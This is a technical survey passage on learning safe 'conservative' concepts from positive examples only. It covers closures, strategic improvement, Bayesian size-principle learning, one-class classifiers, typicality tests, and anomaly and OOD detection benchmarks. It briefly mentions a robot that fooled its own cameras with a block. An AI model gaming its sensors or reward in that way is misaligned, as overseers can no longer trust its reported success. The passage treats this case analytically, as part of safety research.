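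In general, a proper learner exists exactly when two conditions hold. The VC dimension must be finite, and for every tolerance η there must be a fixed length such that any set of positive examples has a list of that many consistent rules, with each instance outside the closure included in at most a fraction η of them. The learner picks a rule from the list at random.

This is little help against an optimizer. The rule {1, 2, M} almost always accepts one wrong instance, M, and an optimizer that can search the finished rule may find and produce it. Randomness protects against instances that were fixed before the learner chose its rule. Natarajan's stricter condition is therefore still the relevant one for a conservative goal. A designer who wants both a simple rule and no false positives has to choose a class that contains its own closures, such as rectangles.

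If the learner may not use randomness, whether a proper learner exists can be undecidable from ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, proved this for a class of VC dimension two on an uncountable set of instances, and showed that the difficulty disappears when the instances can be listed one by one.

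### People who change in order to be accepted

Like an optimizer, people applying for a loan or a job respond to the rule they face, and theorists have worked out how this affects learning. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models each person x as having a set Δ(x) of positions that x could reasonably reach. The learner publishes a rule h. Anyone h rejects moves to a position in Δ(x) that h accepts, if there is one, and everyone else stays put.

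The learner makes an error on x if h disagrees with the truth at any position where x might end up. So if a rejected applicant could reach two accepted positions, one truly good and one not, that counts as an error. This worst-case assumption makes the applicants behave somewhat like an optimizer looking for exceptions.

Suppose borrowers repay their loans exactly when their credit score is at least 650, and anyone can raise their true score by up to 20 points. A lender who sets the cutoff anywhere from 650 to 670 makes no errors, because everyone above the cutoff will repay and anyone between 650 and the cutoff can improve enough to reach it. With a cutoff of 645, the lender could approve borrowers who default, including people who start as low as 625 and raise their scores only to 645.

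Attias and colleagues proved that the closure works for every class that contains its own closures and has finite VC dimension, whatever the sets Δ(x) are. The closure accepts only good positions, so everyone accepted at the start is good, and everyone who moves becomes good. The only errors are good people whom the rule rejects and who cannot reach an accepted position. These people are also errors in the ordinary model without movement, where the usual number of examples keeps their share below e.

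They also give a class that is easy to learn when people can't move, but on which no learner can get its expected error below 1/4 when some can. Let positions run from 0 to 1, with people spread evenly along them, and suppose the good positions are those from 1/4 to 3/4 except for a single point b. People inside that range can't move, while everyone outside it can move anywhere. The learner will almost surely never see an example at b, so it can't tell which point to exclude. If its rule accepts b by mistake, everyone outside the range, half the population, may move there and be wrongly accepted. If it accepts much less to be safe, it rejects too many of the good people who can't move. Without movement, accepting b would add no error because nobody is there.

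Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, found the exact condition for a proper learner to succeed with every possible Δ and every distribution of people. The class must have finite VC dimension and be *nearly minimally consistent*. A class is nearly minimally consistent if, for any finite set of examples that includes a negative and that some rule in the class fits, one of the fitting rules accepts only what all the others accept. The learner outputs that narrowest rule. If it has seen no negatives, it may output any rule that fits, because then almost everyone is probably good and the rule accepts them as they are.

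Sharma and Sun also studied the narrowest rule, the bare list from the number game, which accepts exactly the positive examples. It works if people can move a distance r in any direction and the good people are clustered enough that most of them have an example within reach. Suppose the good people form 100 equal groups, each compact enough that anyone can move to any position in their own group. With about 760 positive examples, there is a 95% chance that every group contains at least one, in which case every good person can reach an accepted position.

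A system that designs objects may also be able to adjust a design that falls just outside a narrow boundary until it falls inside, in which case a narrow rule is less restrictive than the number of rejected instances suggests. This works only if the system can produce a design inside the boundary, which MIRI's system couldn't do when it had to copy a scanned screwdriver exactly.

Attias and colleagues tested the idea on three real datasets and one synthetic one by varying how far rejected people could improve. Models with a heavier penalty for false positives often started with more errors, but their errors fell quickly, sometimes to zero, as people could improve further.

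The main theorems assume realizability, though Sharma and Sun treat some kinds of noise separately. With noise, a positive label no longer proves that a position is safe, since a weak student may pass a test by luck. The model also ignores the effort that good people must make to satisfy an unnecessarily strict rule.

Above all, the movement has to be real. When people can only fake a position, the learner must judge them by their original positions. Sharma and Sun show that if faking has no limits, accepting even one position lets every bad applicant in, so the learner must accept either everyone or nobody. The robot that fooled its own cameras with the block was faking in this sense, so the theorem would not have covered it.

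### Trading size against simplicity

The closure gives equal weight to every rule in the class. If the class includes the list of examples as a rule, that list is in the version space, and the closure shrinks to it. The learner can then generalize only if it has some reason to consider the list less likely than the primes.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum supplied one in his 1999 thesis, which Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, summarises. Suppose someone picks examples at random from the concept, with repeats allowed. If a rule h has |h| members, the probability of drawing a particular sequence of n examples is

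p(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

when h accepts them all, and zero otherwise. This is the *size principle*. Rules with fewer members make the examples more probable, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Multiplying by each rule's prior probability p(h), and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the probability of each rule after seeing the examples.

The table below shows the results for Yudkowsky's positive examples 3, 5, 13 and 19, using only numbers from 1 to 100. In the last column, the bare list starts out 100 times less likely than each of the other rules.

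| Rule | Members | Chance of these four draws | Probability, equal priors | Probability, list penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 | 3% | 25% |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 | 9% | 68% |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 87% | 6% |

Four examples favour "odd numbers from 3 to 19" over "all odd numbers" by (50/9)^4, or about 950 to 1. They favour the primes over the odd numbers from 3 to 19 by only (9/7)^4, or about 2.7 to 1. With equal priors, the hypothesis containing only the four examples beats every other. Murphy makes the same point with the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, which "powers of two except 32" explains slightly better than "powers of two". Only a prior that favours natural or simple rules prevents such narrow hypotheses from winning.

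This provides the exchange rate that Yudkowsky's definition lacked. If each extra bit in a rule's description halves its prior, the best rule is the one that minimizes

length in bits + n × log2(number of members).

With four examples, narrowing the concept from 9 members to 7 justifies 1.5 bits of extra description, while narrowing it from 50 to 9 justifies 9.9 bits. So the learner prefers "prime" to "odd" only if "prime" takes less than 1.5 bits more to express. More examples justify a more complicated rule, so with 40 examples that all happened to be prime, it could take up to 14.5 bits more. The answer still depends on the language used to measure description length, so the designer's choice of features matters here too.

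The learner can add up the probabilities of all the rules that accept a given number instead of picking one rule. With the penalised list, 7 has a 94% chance of belonging to the concept, 9 a 25% chance, and 99 about a 1 in 3,800 chance. If the learner accepts only numbers that are certain to belong, the set it accepts is again the closure.

Measurements such as salt content work similarly. Murphy applies Tenenbaum's method to ranges of healthy cholesterol and insulin levels, again using only positive examples. Take one such measurement, with n examples that span a width w, and a prior that favours no particular position or scale. The probability that the concept extends a distance t beyond the outermost example works out as

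1 / (1 + t/w)^(n − 1).

A point that lies outside the examples' range by a tenth of the range's width has about a 42% chance of belonging to the concept after 10 examples, and about a 1 in 12,500 chance after 100. The boundary is gradual at first and sharpens toward the smallest interval containing the examples as more are added.

All of this assumes what Murphy calls *strong sampling*, meaning that the examples were drawn at random from the concept itself. Under *weak sampling*, someone draws numbers from the whole range and then labels them. A run of primes would then be a result of the draw and give no evidence about the concept, so among the rules that fit, smaller ones would no longer be favoured. In Murphy's example with 16, 8, 2 and 64, three rules fit equally well under weak sampling, including "all numbers below 100", so even 87 has a one-in-three chance of belonging.

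Trainers who collect examples by hand may satisfy neither assumption. If they buy all their burritos from a shop that sells only beef, a learner that assumes strong sampling will treat the absence of bean burritos as evidence that they fall outside the concept.

The probabilistic version lacks the closure's certainty but still gives some protection against an optimizer. If the learner accepts only instances with at least a 99% chance of belonging, each accepted instance has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. This limit holds even for an instance that an optimizer selected, provided the optimizer knows no more about the intended concept than the learner does. But the limit depends on the prior being correct. A learner with no rule that mentions toxins will be 99% sure that a poisoned burrito belongs. Even with a correct prior, if an optimizer makes a thousand different burritos, each right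 at the 99% threshold, about ten of them will be bad.

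## Fitting a boundary to noisy data with one-class classifiers

The closure rules out false positives only if every label is correct and the learner's class contains the intended concept. Trainers with 200 real burritos can seldom be sure of either. If someone labels one badly oversalted burrito as good, the smallest rectangle expands to include it and everything between it and the other good burritos. Adding more good examples can't shrink the rectangle. Often nobody knows whether a rectangle is even the right shape.

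A *one-class classifier* does not provide the guarantee and tolerates such mistakes. It learns from examples of a single class and rejects whatever is unlike them. It accepts a chosen share of those examples, such as 95%, and as little else as possible.

### The smallest region

Suppose good burritos follow some probability distribution. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of its probability. With a bell curve, the region could leave out the left tail, the right tail or a thin slice from the middle.

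The usual choice is the *minimum-volume set*, the smallest region that holds the required share. It consists of the points where the density p(x), the probability per unit of volume around x, exceeds some threshold λ, so it is also called a density level set. A region that included a sparse patch and left out a dense one would not be the smallest, because swapping the sparse patch for a piece of the dense one with the same probability would shrink the region.

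This gives "accepts little else" a meaning when there are too many instances to count, but which instances are left out depends on the quantity the trainers measure. Suppose good burritos contain from 1 to 100 milligrams per kilogram of capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the trainers record milligrams of capsaicin per kilogram of burrito, the density is highest at the mild end, so the smallest region holding 90% of the burritos runs from 1 to 63 and leaves out the hottest. If they record kilograms of burrito per milligram of capsaicin, the density is highest at the hot end, so the smallest region leaves out the mildest burritos, those below about 1.6 milligrams per kilogram. On the logarithmic scale the density is flat, so all regions holding 90% are the same size.

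Switching from milligrams to micrograms would change nothing, because it enlarges every region by the same factor. But the most common methods are sensitive even to a simple change of units like this.

### Support vector methods

Estimating a density over many features takes a lot of data, but a classifier needs only the boundary. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) therefore designed the one-class support vector machine to find a simple region such that a new point from the same distribution as the training data falls outside it with a probability of at most ν (nu), which the user chooses.

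It starts with a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two instances are. The usual one is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2s²),

which equals 1 for identical instances and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The width s sets how quickly it falls. The classifier gives a new instance a score, which is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold ρ. To find the weights and the threshold, it solves this problem for n examples:

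minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here Φ maps instances into a space where the inner product of two instances' images equals their similarity, and w·Φ(x) is the score of x. The slack ξᵢ is how far example i's score falls below the threshold ρ. Raising ρ while keeping w short tightens the region, and the last term penalizes leaving examples outside it.

The parameter ν caps the share of examples left outside the boundary. In the solution, the examples' weights add up to 1, and every example outside the boundary has the maximum allowed weight, 1/(νn). At most νn examples can therefore be outside. With 200 examples and ν = 0.05, the maximum weight is 0.1, so at most 10 examples can be outside.

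The boundary also depends heavily on the kernel width. Suppose the 200 examples are 100 small breakfast burritos and 100 large dinner burritos. On a suitably scaled graph of weight against salt, each group fills a disc of radius 1, and the centres of the discs are 10 units apart.

| Kernel width | Accepted region | A burrito halfway between the groups | A new burrito like the breakfast ones |
|---|---|---|---|
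| 1,000 | One circle around both groups | Accepted | Usually accepted |
| 1 | Two separate blobs | Rejected | Usually accepted |
| 0.001 | 200 islands, shrunk to points | Rejected | Rejected |

With a very wide kernel, the similarity falls almost exactly in proportion to squared distance, so the boundary is a circle. Since at most 10 examples can be outside the circle, it must contain at least 90 from each group. Its area is at least eight times the combined area of the two discs, and most of it contains no examples.

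When the width is 1, a burrito halfway between the groups is at least 4 units from every example. Its score is at most exp(−8), or about 0.0003, while the threshold is at least 0.067.

When the width is far smaller than the gaps between examples, each example is similar only to itself. The solution gives all 200 examples the same weight, 0.005, and sets the threshold at 0.005. Only the examples reach that threshold, so the learned concept is just a list of them, like the bare list in the number game.

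All three boundaries stay within the cap of 10. So ν limits how many examples the classifier excludes, but not how much empty space it accepts. In the last case, ν doesn't prevent the classifier from rejecting every new burrito.

*Support vector data description* approaches the same problem through geometry. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, fit the smallest ball around the examples, with centre a and radius R:

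minimize R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

If C = 1/(νn), at most νn examples fall outside the ball, as before. Replacing plain distance with a kernel allows more flexible shapes, and with the kernel above the two methods produce the same boundary. Tax and Duin's version can also use negative examples to tighten the ball, so the trainers could add the near misses they have, even if those don't cover every danger.

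Choosing the width remains difficult. Tax and Duin (2001) explained that examples of one class support only one side of the boundary, so it is hard to tell how tightly it should fit in each feature direction. In *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, they proposed scattering artificial outliers uniformly around the data and counting how many the classifier accepts. The count gives an estimate of the accepted region's volume, which the user can weigh against the share of good examples the classifier rejects. But outliers that are uniform in one set of features are not uniform in another, so this method also has the capsaicin problem.

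Using a single width for all features also makes the choice of units matter. If the trainers record weight and salt in grams, a difference of 50 grams in weight outweighs a difference of 2 grams in salt. If they record weight in kilograms, the differences become 0.05 and 2, and salt dominates. Rescaling each feature by its spread removes the dependence on units, but it gives one standard deviation of salt the same importance as one of weight.

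The cap also doesn't distinguish bad labels from rare good cases. If 5 of the 200 burritos contain beans and lie far from the rest, the classifier may leave out those 5 and keep a mislabelled burrito that looks ordinary. The trainers would have to inspect the rejected examples to find out whether they were mislabelled or just rare.

### Isolation forests and Deep SVDD

Isolation forests, which Fei Tony Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, don't measure distance at all. They exploit the fact that unusual points are easy to separate from the others:

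1. Draw a random subset of the examples, typically 256.
2. Pick a feature at random, then pick a random cutting point between its lowest and highest values in the subset.
3. Split the subset there, and keep splitting each part in the same way until every example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
4. Repeat this for many trees, and record how many cuts a new instance passes through on average before it reaches the end of a branch.

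If that average is h, the anomaly score is 2^(−h/c), where c is the average expected for a subset of that size. For 256 examples, c is about 10.2. An instance that averages 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that averages 3 scores about 0.82. The user then chooses a cutoff score.

Changing grams to kilograms makes no difference here, since each cut falls at random within the range of one feature. But the method is a poor fit for conservative concepts for two reasons. Every cut lies within the range of the examples, so a burrito a thousand times saltier than any example follows the same branches as one just beyond the saltiest, and gets the same score. And if every example contains zero toxin, there is no range to cut, so the trees never split on toxin, whereas the smallest box in the previous section rejected any trace of it.

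*Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) blames the uneven performance of such classical methods on their fixed geometry and their dependence on how people prepare the data. One response is to let a neural network learn the features. Deep SVDD, which Lukas Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network φ with parameters W to map the examples close to a point c that the designers fix in advance:

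minimize (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖².

The distance of a new instance from c is its anomaly score. The last term keeps the parameters small.

A network can trivially satisfy this objective by mapping every input to c. Designers can block that exact solution, for instance by removing the constant terms from the network's layers, but the objective still favours discarding differences between inputs, whether or not they matter to people. If no example contains toxin, a network can ignore toxin without doing worse on the objective.

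### The most probable instance is not a typical one

Designers might instead estimate the density directly and make the system's goal to produce whatever has the highest density. The problem with this is clear in a standard Gaussian distribution with 1,000 dimensions, meaning 1,000 independent measurements that each have mean 0 and variance 1.

The squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 1,000 squared measurements, each averaging 1, so it is close to 1,000 and the distance is close to √1,000, or 31.6. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, so nearly every sample lies between 29 and 34 from the centre. Yet the density is highest at the centre, where it is about 10^217 (e^500) times the density at a distance of 31.6. Hardly any samples fall near the centre because so little of the volume is there. Halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2^1,000.

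A classifier that accepts the densest region gives its highest score to the centre, where all 1,000 measurements are exactly average. No sample resembles this point, so the high score does little harm when the classifier only labels samples. But an optimizer that maximizes density will produce an object with these measurements.

Taylor made the same point in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, where she imagined a system that learns a probability distribution over files specifying where every atom in a burrito goes. A commenter suggested making burritos with low information content relative to good recipes, which amounts to making highly probable ones. Taylor replied that under almost any distribution, such burritos would be "small, cold, crystalline ones". The atoms of a warm burrito can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, so each arrangement has a minute probability.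 A small, cold crystal allows far fewer arrangements, so each can be more probable, even though almost no real burrito is a crystal. Drawing a burrito at random from the learned distribution would avoid this problem, because warm burritos together have nearly all the probability.

Neural networks that estimate densities have a related problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested three kinds of deep generative model, which are networks that learn a probability distribution over images. They trained the models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of subjects including dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of pictures they had trained on. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar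 images are "simpler" than the training images.

A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that familiar images lie in the model's *typical set* and need not lie where its density is highest. A batch of N inputs is typical if

|H + (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)| ≤ ε,

where H is the distribution's entropy, the average of −log p(x), and ε is a tolerance. The test therefore rejects a batch whose average log-likelihood is unusually high as well as one where it is unusually low. It caught the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases from 2018.

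In the Gaussian example, the typicality test rejects the centre. But the density depends only on the distance from the centre, so the test accepts any single point at a distance of 31.6, including one with a first measurement of 31.6 and 999 measurements of zero. Real samples rarely contain a measurement larger than 5. The test therefore still lets an optimizer search a whole sphere of points, and although most of them look like the samples, some don't.

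### What a perfect density leaves open

Le Lan and Dinh argued that even a perfectly trained model would not settle which objects are anomalous. They proposed that, given unlimited data, any method should classify an object the same way when it is described differently without losing information. A photograph of a dog remains a photograph of a dog whether the computer stores its colours directly or in some other reversible code.

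Density violates this principle. If f is a reversible change of description, the density at the new point f(x) is p(x) divided by the factor by which f stretches the volume around x. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises it, which is why the smallest region depended on how the trainers recorded capsaicin. Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable f can give each point almost any chosen positive density. Another f makes the density equal to 1 everywhere, and then neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can reject anything. For two or more dimensions, they also found a change of description that swaps the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

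They admitted that people rarely design features to mislead a detector, but they also gave an example with ordinary colour values and an exactly known density. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. The white pixels stand out to a person. But the black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so the two have equal density. The methods therefore reject only the dark grey, which is hard to tell from black.

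Researchers disagree about what this implies for the house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh report that a concurrent paper attributes the problem to errors in the models, assuming that the familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap. They doubt this assumption, because even slight random noise in the pixels makes every image possible under both distributions. Both explanations could be right, since a model can be inaccurate and also use badly chosen coordinates.

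Their preferred fix is to score an instance by the ratio p(x)/b(x), where b is a *background distribution* describing where anomalies might come from. Changing how instances are described rescales both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. An ordinary density threshold is the special case in which b is uniform. The trainers must then choose b, which requires some idea of what anomalies look like. For burritos, a background of random arrangements of atoms would favour anything resembling food, poisoned or not. A background of food that people have found unsafe would be more useful, but it would bring back much of the work of listing poisons.

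### Results on current benchmarks

Benchmarks for one-class methods use datasets with labelled anomalies but hide the labels during training. In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 2,446 such datasets, all tables of numbers. They trained each method on half of the normal items and tested it on the other half mixed with the anomalies. The rankings below are based on how well each method puts the true anomalies at the top of its list.

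| Method | Average rank out of 14 | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer, a pretrained network that needs no fitting | 4.84 | 69% |
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, a density estimator | 4.88 | 68% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 6.68 | 55% |
| One-class support vector machine | 8.15 | 44% |
| Isolation forest | 9.56 | 34% |

The figures for the classical methods are averages over many settings, such as different kernel widths, while OutFormer has no settings to choose. A well-tuned support vector machine would do better than the average reported for it. But trainers who have seen no anomalies can't easily tell which setting is best, so the average may be a fair guide to the performance they should expect. The deep methods tested, which did not include Deep SVDD, mostly did worse than the classical ones, largely because their performance depended more on their settings.

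These results also cast doubt on the older standard, ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets. Ding and colleagues concluded that its anomalies mostly resemble random noise added to every feature, which explains why simple distance to the nearest neighbours does so well on it. Such anomalies are very different from a bean burrito with a trace of ricin, which is ordinary except for one ingredient.

In *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) passed each item through a network with random, untrained weights. They then measured how far the output was from the average output for normal items, allowing for how much normal items vary in each direction. This method averaged an AUROC of 0.864 across 47 ADBench datasets, the highest of the methods they compared. A high score on ADBench is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned what makes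 its examples good.

Some of the 800 synthetic datasets in the newer collection are harder because they contain anomalies in which every feature has an ordinary value but the combination is unusual, much like the burrito with two additives that are toxic only together. Of the real datasets, Ding and colleagues kept only those in which a classifier trained on labelled anomalies could distinguish them from normal instances, with an AUROC of at least 0.6 in the part devoted to faults, fraud and the like. The features in these datasets therefore carry some information about the anomalies, so the collection can't be used to test what happens when the trainers fail to measure the toxin. Classifiers trained on labelled anomalies also did much better than the one-class methods, so the features held information that the one-class methods did not use.

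For images, the standard benchmark is MVTec AD, which has 15 categories of manufactured objects and materials. Each category is a separate one-class problem (*Mahalanobis PatchCore*, 2026). The screw category has 320 training images and 160 test images, 119 of which show defects. Yi and colleagues' untrained networks detected defective images with an average AUROC of 0.904 across MVTec AD and a second collection, VisA. A successor, MVTec AD 2, adds transparent, reflective and overlapping objects, and more variation among normal objects. Mainstream methods perform poorly on it, according to *SuperAD* (2025). *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) describes critical gaps between academic tests and what factories need.

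One such gap is the number of anomalies. Three quarters of the screws in the test set are defective, but in most real settings the chance of an anomaly is only slightly above zero, according to *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020). That paper criticises the same habit in time series benchmarks. Suppose one burrito in 1,000 is bad, and a classifier catches 90% of the bad ones while rejecting 5% of the good. Out of 100,000 burritos, it rejects 90 bad ones and accepts the other 10, but it also rejects 4,995 good ones. A person checking the rejects would throw out about 55 good burritos for every bad one unless they had a better test.

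The benchmarks also don't test classifiers against optimizers. Their anomalies come from factory faults, existing labels or random generators, not from a search for inputs the classifier would accept.

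## Testing whether a neural network recognises unfamiliar inputs

One-class methods need only good examples. In practice, designers often have a neural network that already sorts inputs into classes, and they want a warning when an input belongs to none of those classes. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A network trained only on cats and dogs, for example, has to output "cat" or "dog" even when it is given a photograph of an aeroplane. Researchers therefore add a detector, which computes a score from the network's calculations and flags inputs with low scores. Most tests of these detectors use ordinary photographs that haven't been altered to fool them.

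### How the scores work

A network turns an input x into a list of numbers e(x), its *features*. The final layer turns the features into one number per class, f_c(x), called a *logit*. Two common scores use only the logits:

maximum softmax probability = max_c exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

energy score = log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The first is the probability that the network assigns to its top class. It depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 6, 0 and 0 give 99.5%, and so do logits of 1, −5 and −5. The energy score falls from about 6 to about 1 between these two cases, so it can flag an input that provides little evidence for any class. (Some papers reverse its sign.)

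Other scores use the features. The *Mahalanobis score* measures how far an input is from the nearest class average:

−min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and S measures how much features vary within classes. A difference of 1 unit from the average adds 100 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.01 where it is 10. Switching a feature from grams to kilograms therefore doesn't change the distance, whereas it does affect the support vector methods. The *nearest-neighbour score* is minus the distance from the input's features to those of its k-th closest training example. It doesn't require any assumption about the shape of each class, but the designer has to store the features of the training examples.

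### Setting the threshold

A designer can set the threshold using familiar inputs alone, for example by scoring 1,000 images that the network didn't train on and choosing the score that 950 of them exceed. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts, which are false positives for a goal concept. It depends on what those inputs are like, so researchers need examples of them to estimate it.

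Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured miss rates at this threshold for 14 networks. The familiar images came from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and one set of unfamiliar images, ImageNet-OOD, came from other classes. A standard network, ResNet-50, missed 77% of the unfamiliar images when the detector used the maximum softmax probability. DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, missed 45% when the detector used the largest logit. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar:

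| Per 10,000 inputs | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and accepted | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Familiar but flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Unfamiliar and flagged | 23 | 55 |
| Unfamiliar but accepted | 77 | 45 |

Even with the larger network, a person checking the flagged inputs would find nine false alarms for every unfamiliar input, and 45 unfamiliar inputs would go unchecked. Catching more of those 45 means flagging more of the familiar inputs too.

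*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and reports the share of familiar ones it flags. Both papers call their figure FPR@95, so two results under that name may not be comparable. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

### New classes and changed conditions

An input can be unfamiliar because it belongs to a new class or because the conditions have changed. A blurred or cartoon dog looks unlike the dogs in the training photographs, but it is still a dog. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept it, since a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call it unknown. The bean burrito raises the same issue for a conservative concept.

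Researchers also separate *near-OOD* inputs, which resemble the familiar ones, from *far-OOD* inputs, which don't. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD images differ only in class, while far-OOD images also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, the small pictures from the previous section, photographs of apples and bottles are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide this clearly, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors handled them. Because of this grouping, near-OOD images are, as expected, harder to detect on the ImageNet benchmark.

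Errors in the test sets can badly distort the scores. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class the network had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911. Errors can also make the task too easy. In the first version of OpenOOD, some methods trained on outliers from the same categories as the test outliers, which turned the task into ordinary classification. One safeguard is to check images by hand. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two hand-checked sets: NINCO (5,879 images from 64 classes) and ImageNet-OOD (31,807 images from 637 classes).

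### Results on OpenOOD and since

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods, and the table shows the AUROCs for some of them. The last method, ASH, modifies the network's internal activity before computing a score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
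| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH did best of these methods on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours did well on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the simplest score on ImageNet's near-OOD images. A designer can't assume that the best method on one dataset will work well on another.

Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the familiar classes to the test and counted them as familiar. Most methods then lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet. The AUROC for maximum softmax probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61. Many detectors were evidently flagging familiar objects because they looked different.

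*Outlier exposure* tries to improve detection by training on some unfamiliar inputs. It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = average over familiar (x, y) of CE(f(x), y) + α × average over outliers x′ of CE(f(x′), u)

CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer, u gives every class equal probability, and α sets the weight of the new term. The network thus learns to spread its probability evenly when it encounters an outlier. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this produced a near-OOD AUROC of 0.88, while no method without outliers exceeded 0.81. Zhang and colleagues explain that the training outliers resembled one of the near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, it scored 0.81 and several methods without outliers did better, so the training outliers helped mainly with images similar to them.

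Newer detectors use *vision-language models* such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images to measure how well a picture matches a phrase. A detector can compare a picture with the names of the familiar classes and with thousands of other words, then flag it as unfamiliar if the other words account for too much of the total match. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, choose 2,000 such words that match typical familiar images poorly. They also turn test images that seem clearly unfamiliar into additional "words", so their detector adapts to the images it encounters.

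Their method scored 0.97 on ImageNet's far-OOD images and 0.82 on the near ones. Zhang and colleagues had already reached 0.96 and 0.82 in 2023 by combining ASH with a training method that mixes distorted copies of each image. The newer method doesn't need a network trained on the familiar classes, but near-OOD detection hardly improved. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal language model, which handles both pictures and text, and reports scores of about 99 out of 100 when the familiar images show food and the unfamiliar ones are far-OOD. A related 2026 benchmark, *OODBench*, measures how well vision-language models perform on unfamiliar data, so a model can do well without flagging any of the data as unfamiliar.

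### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't fix the basic problem with these detectors, which is that they don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature methods measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and logit methods measure whether the network is uncertain which familiar class to choose. A network trained only to separate familiar classes may also never learn the features that would show an input came from a different distribution.

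For example, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC on dogs was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To find out how much of the error comes from such overlap, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the networks' features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Training on the unfamiliar images gave the oracle an advantage that no real detector has. When tested on new images from the same sets, it still couldn't fully separate familiar from unfamiliar on the harder ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature method. That is slightly too strong, because a detector with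 a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one can't, although no detector can separate identical features.

The Mahalanobis score did much worse than the oracle, so the features often contained useful information that the score did not use. Li and colleagues found the directions in feature space that best separated the familiar images from each unfamiliar set. Using only those directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. Among the networks tested, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers.

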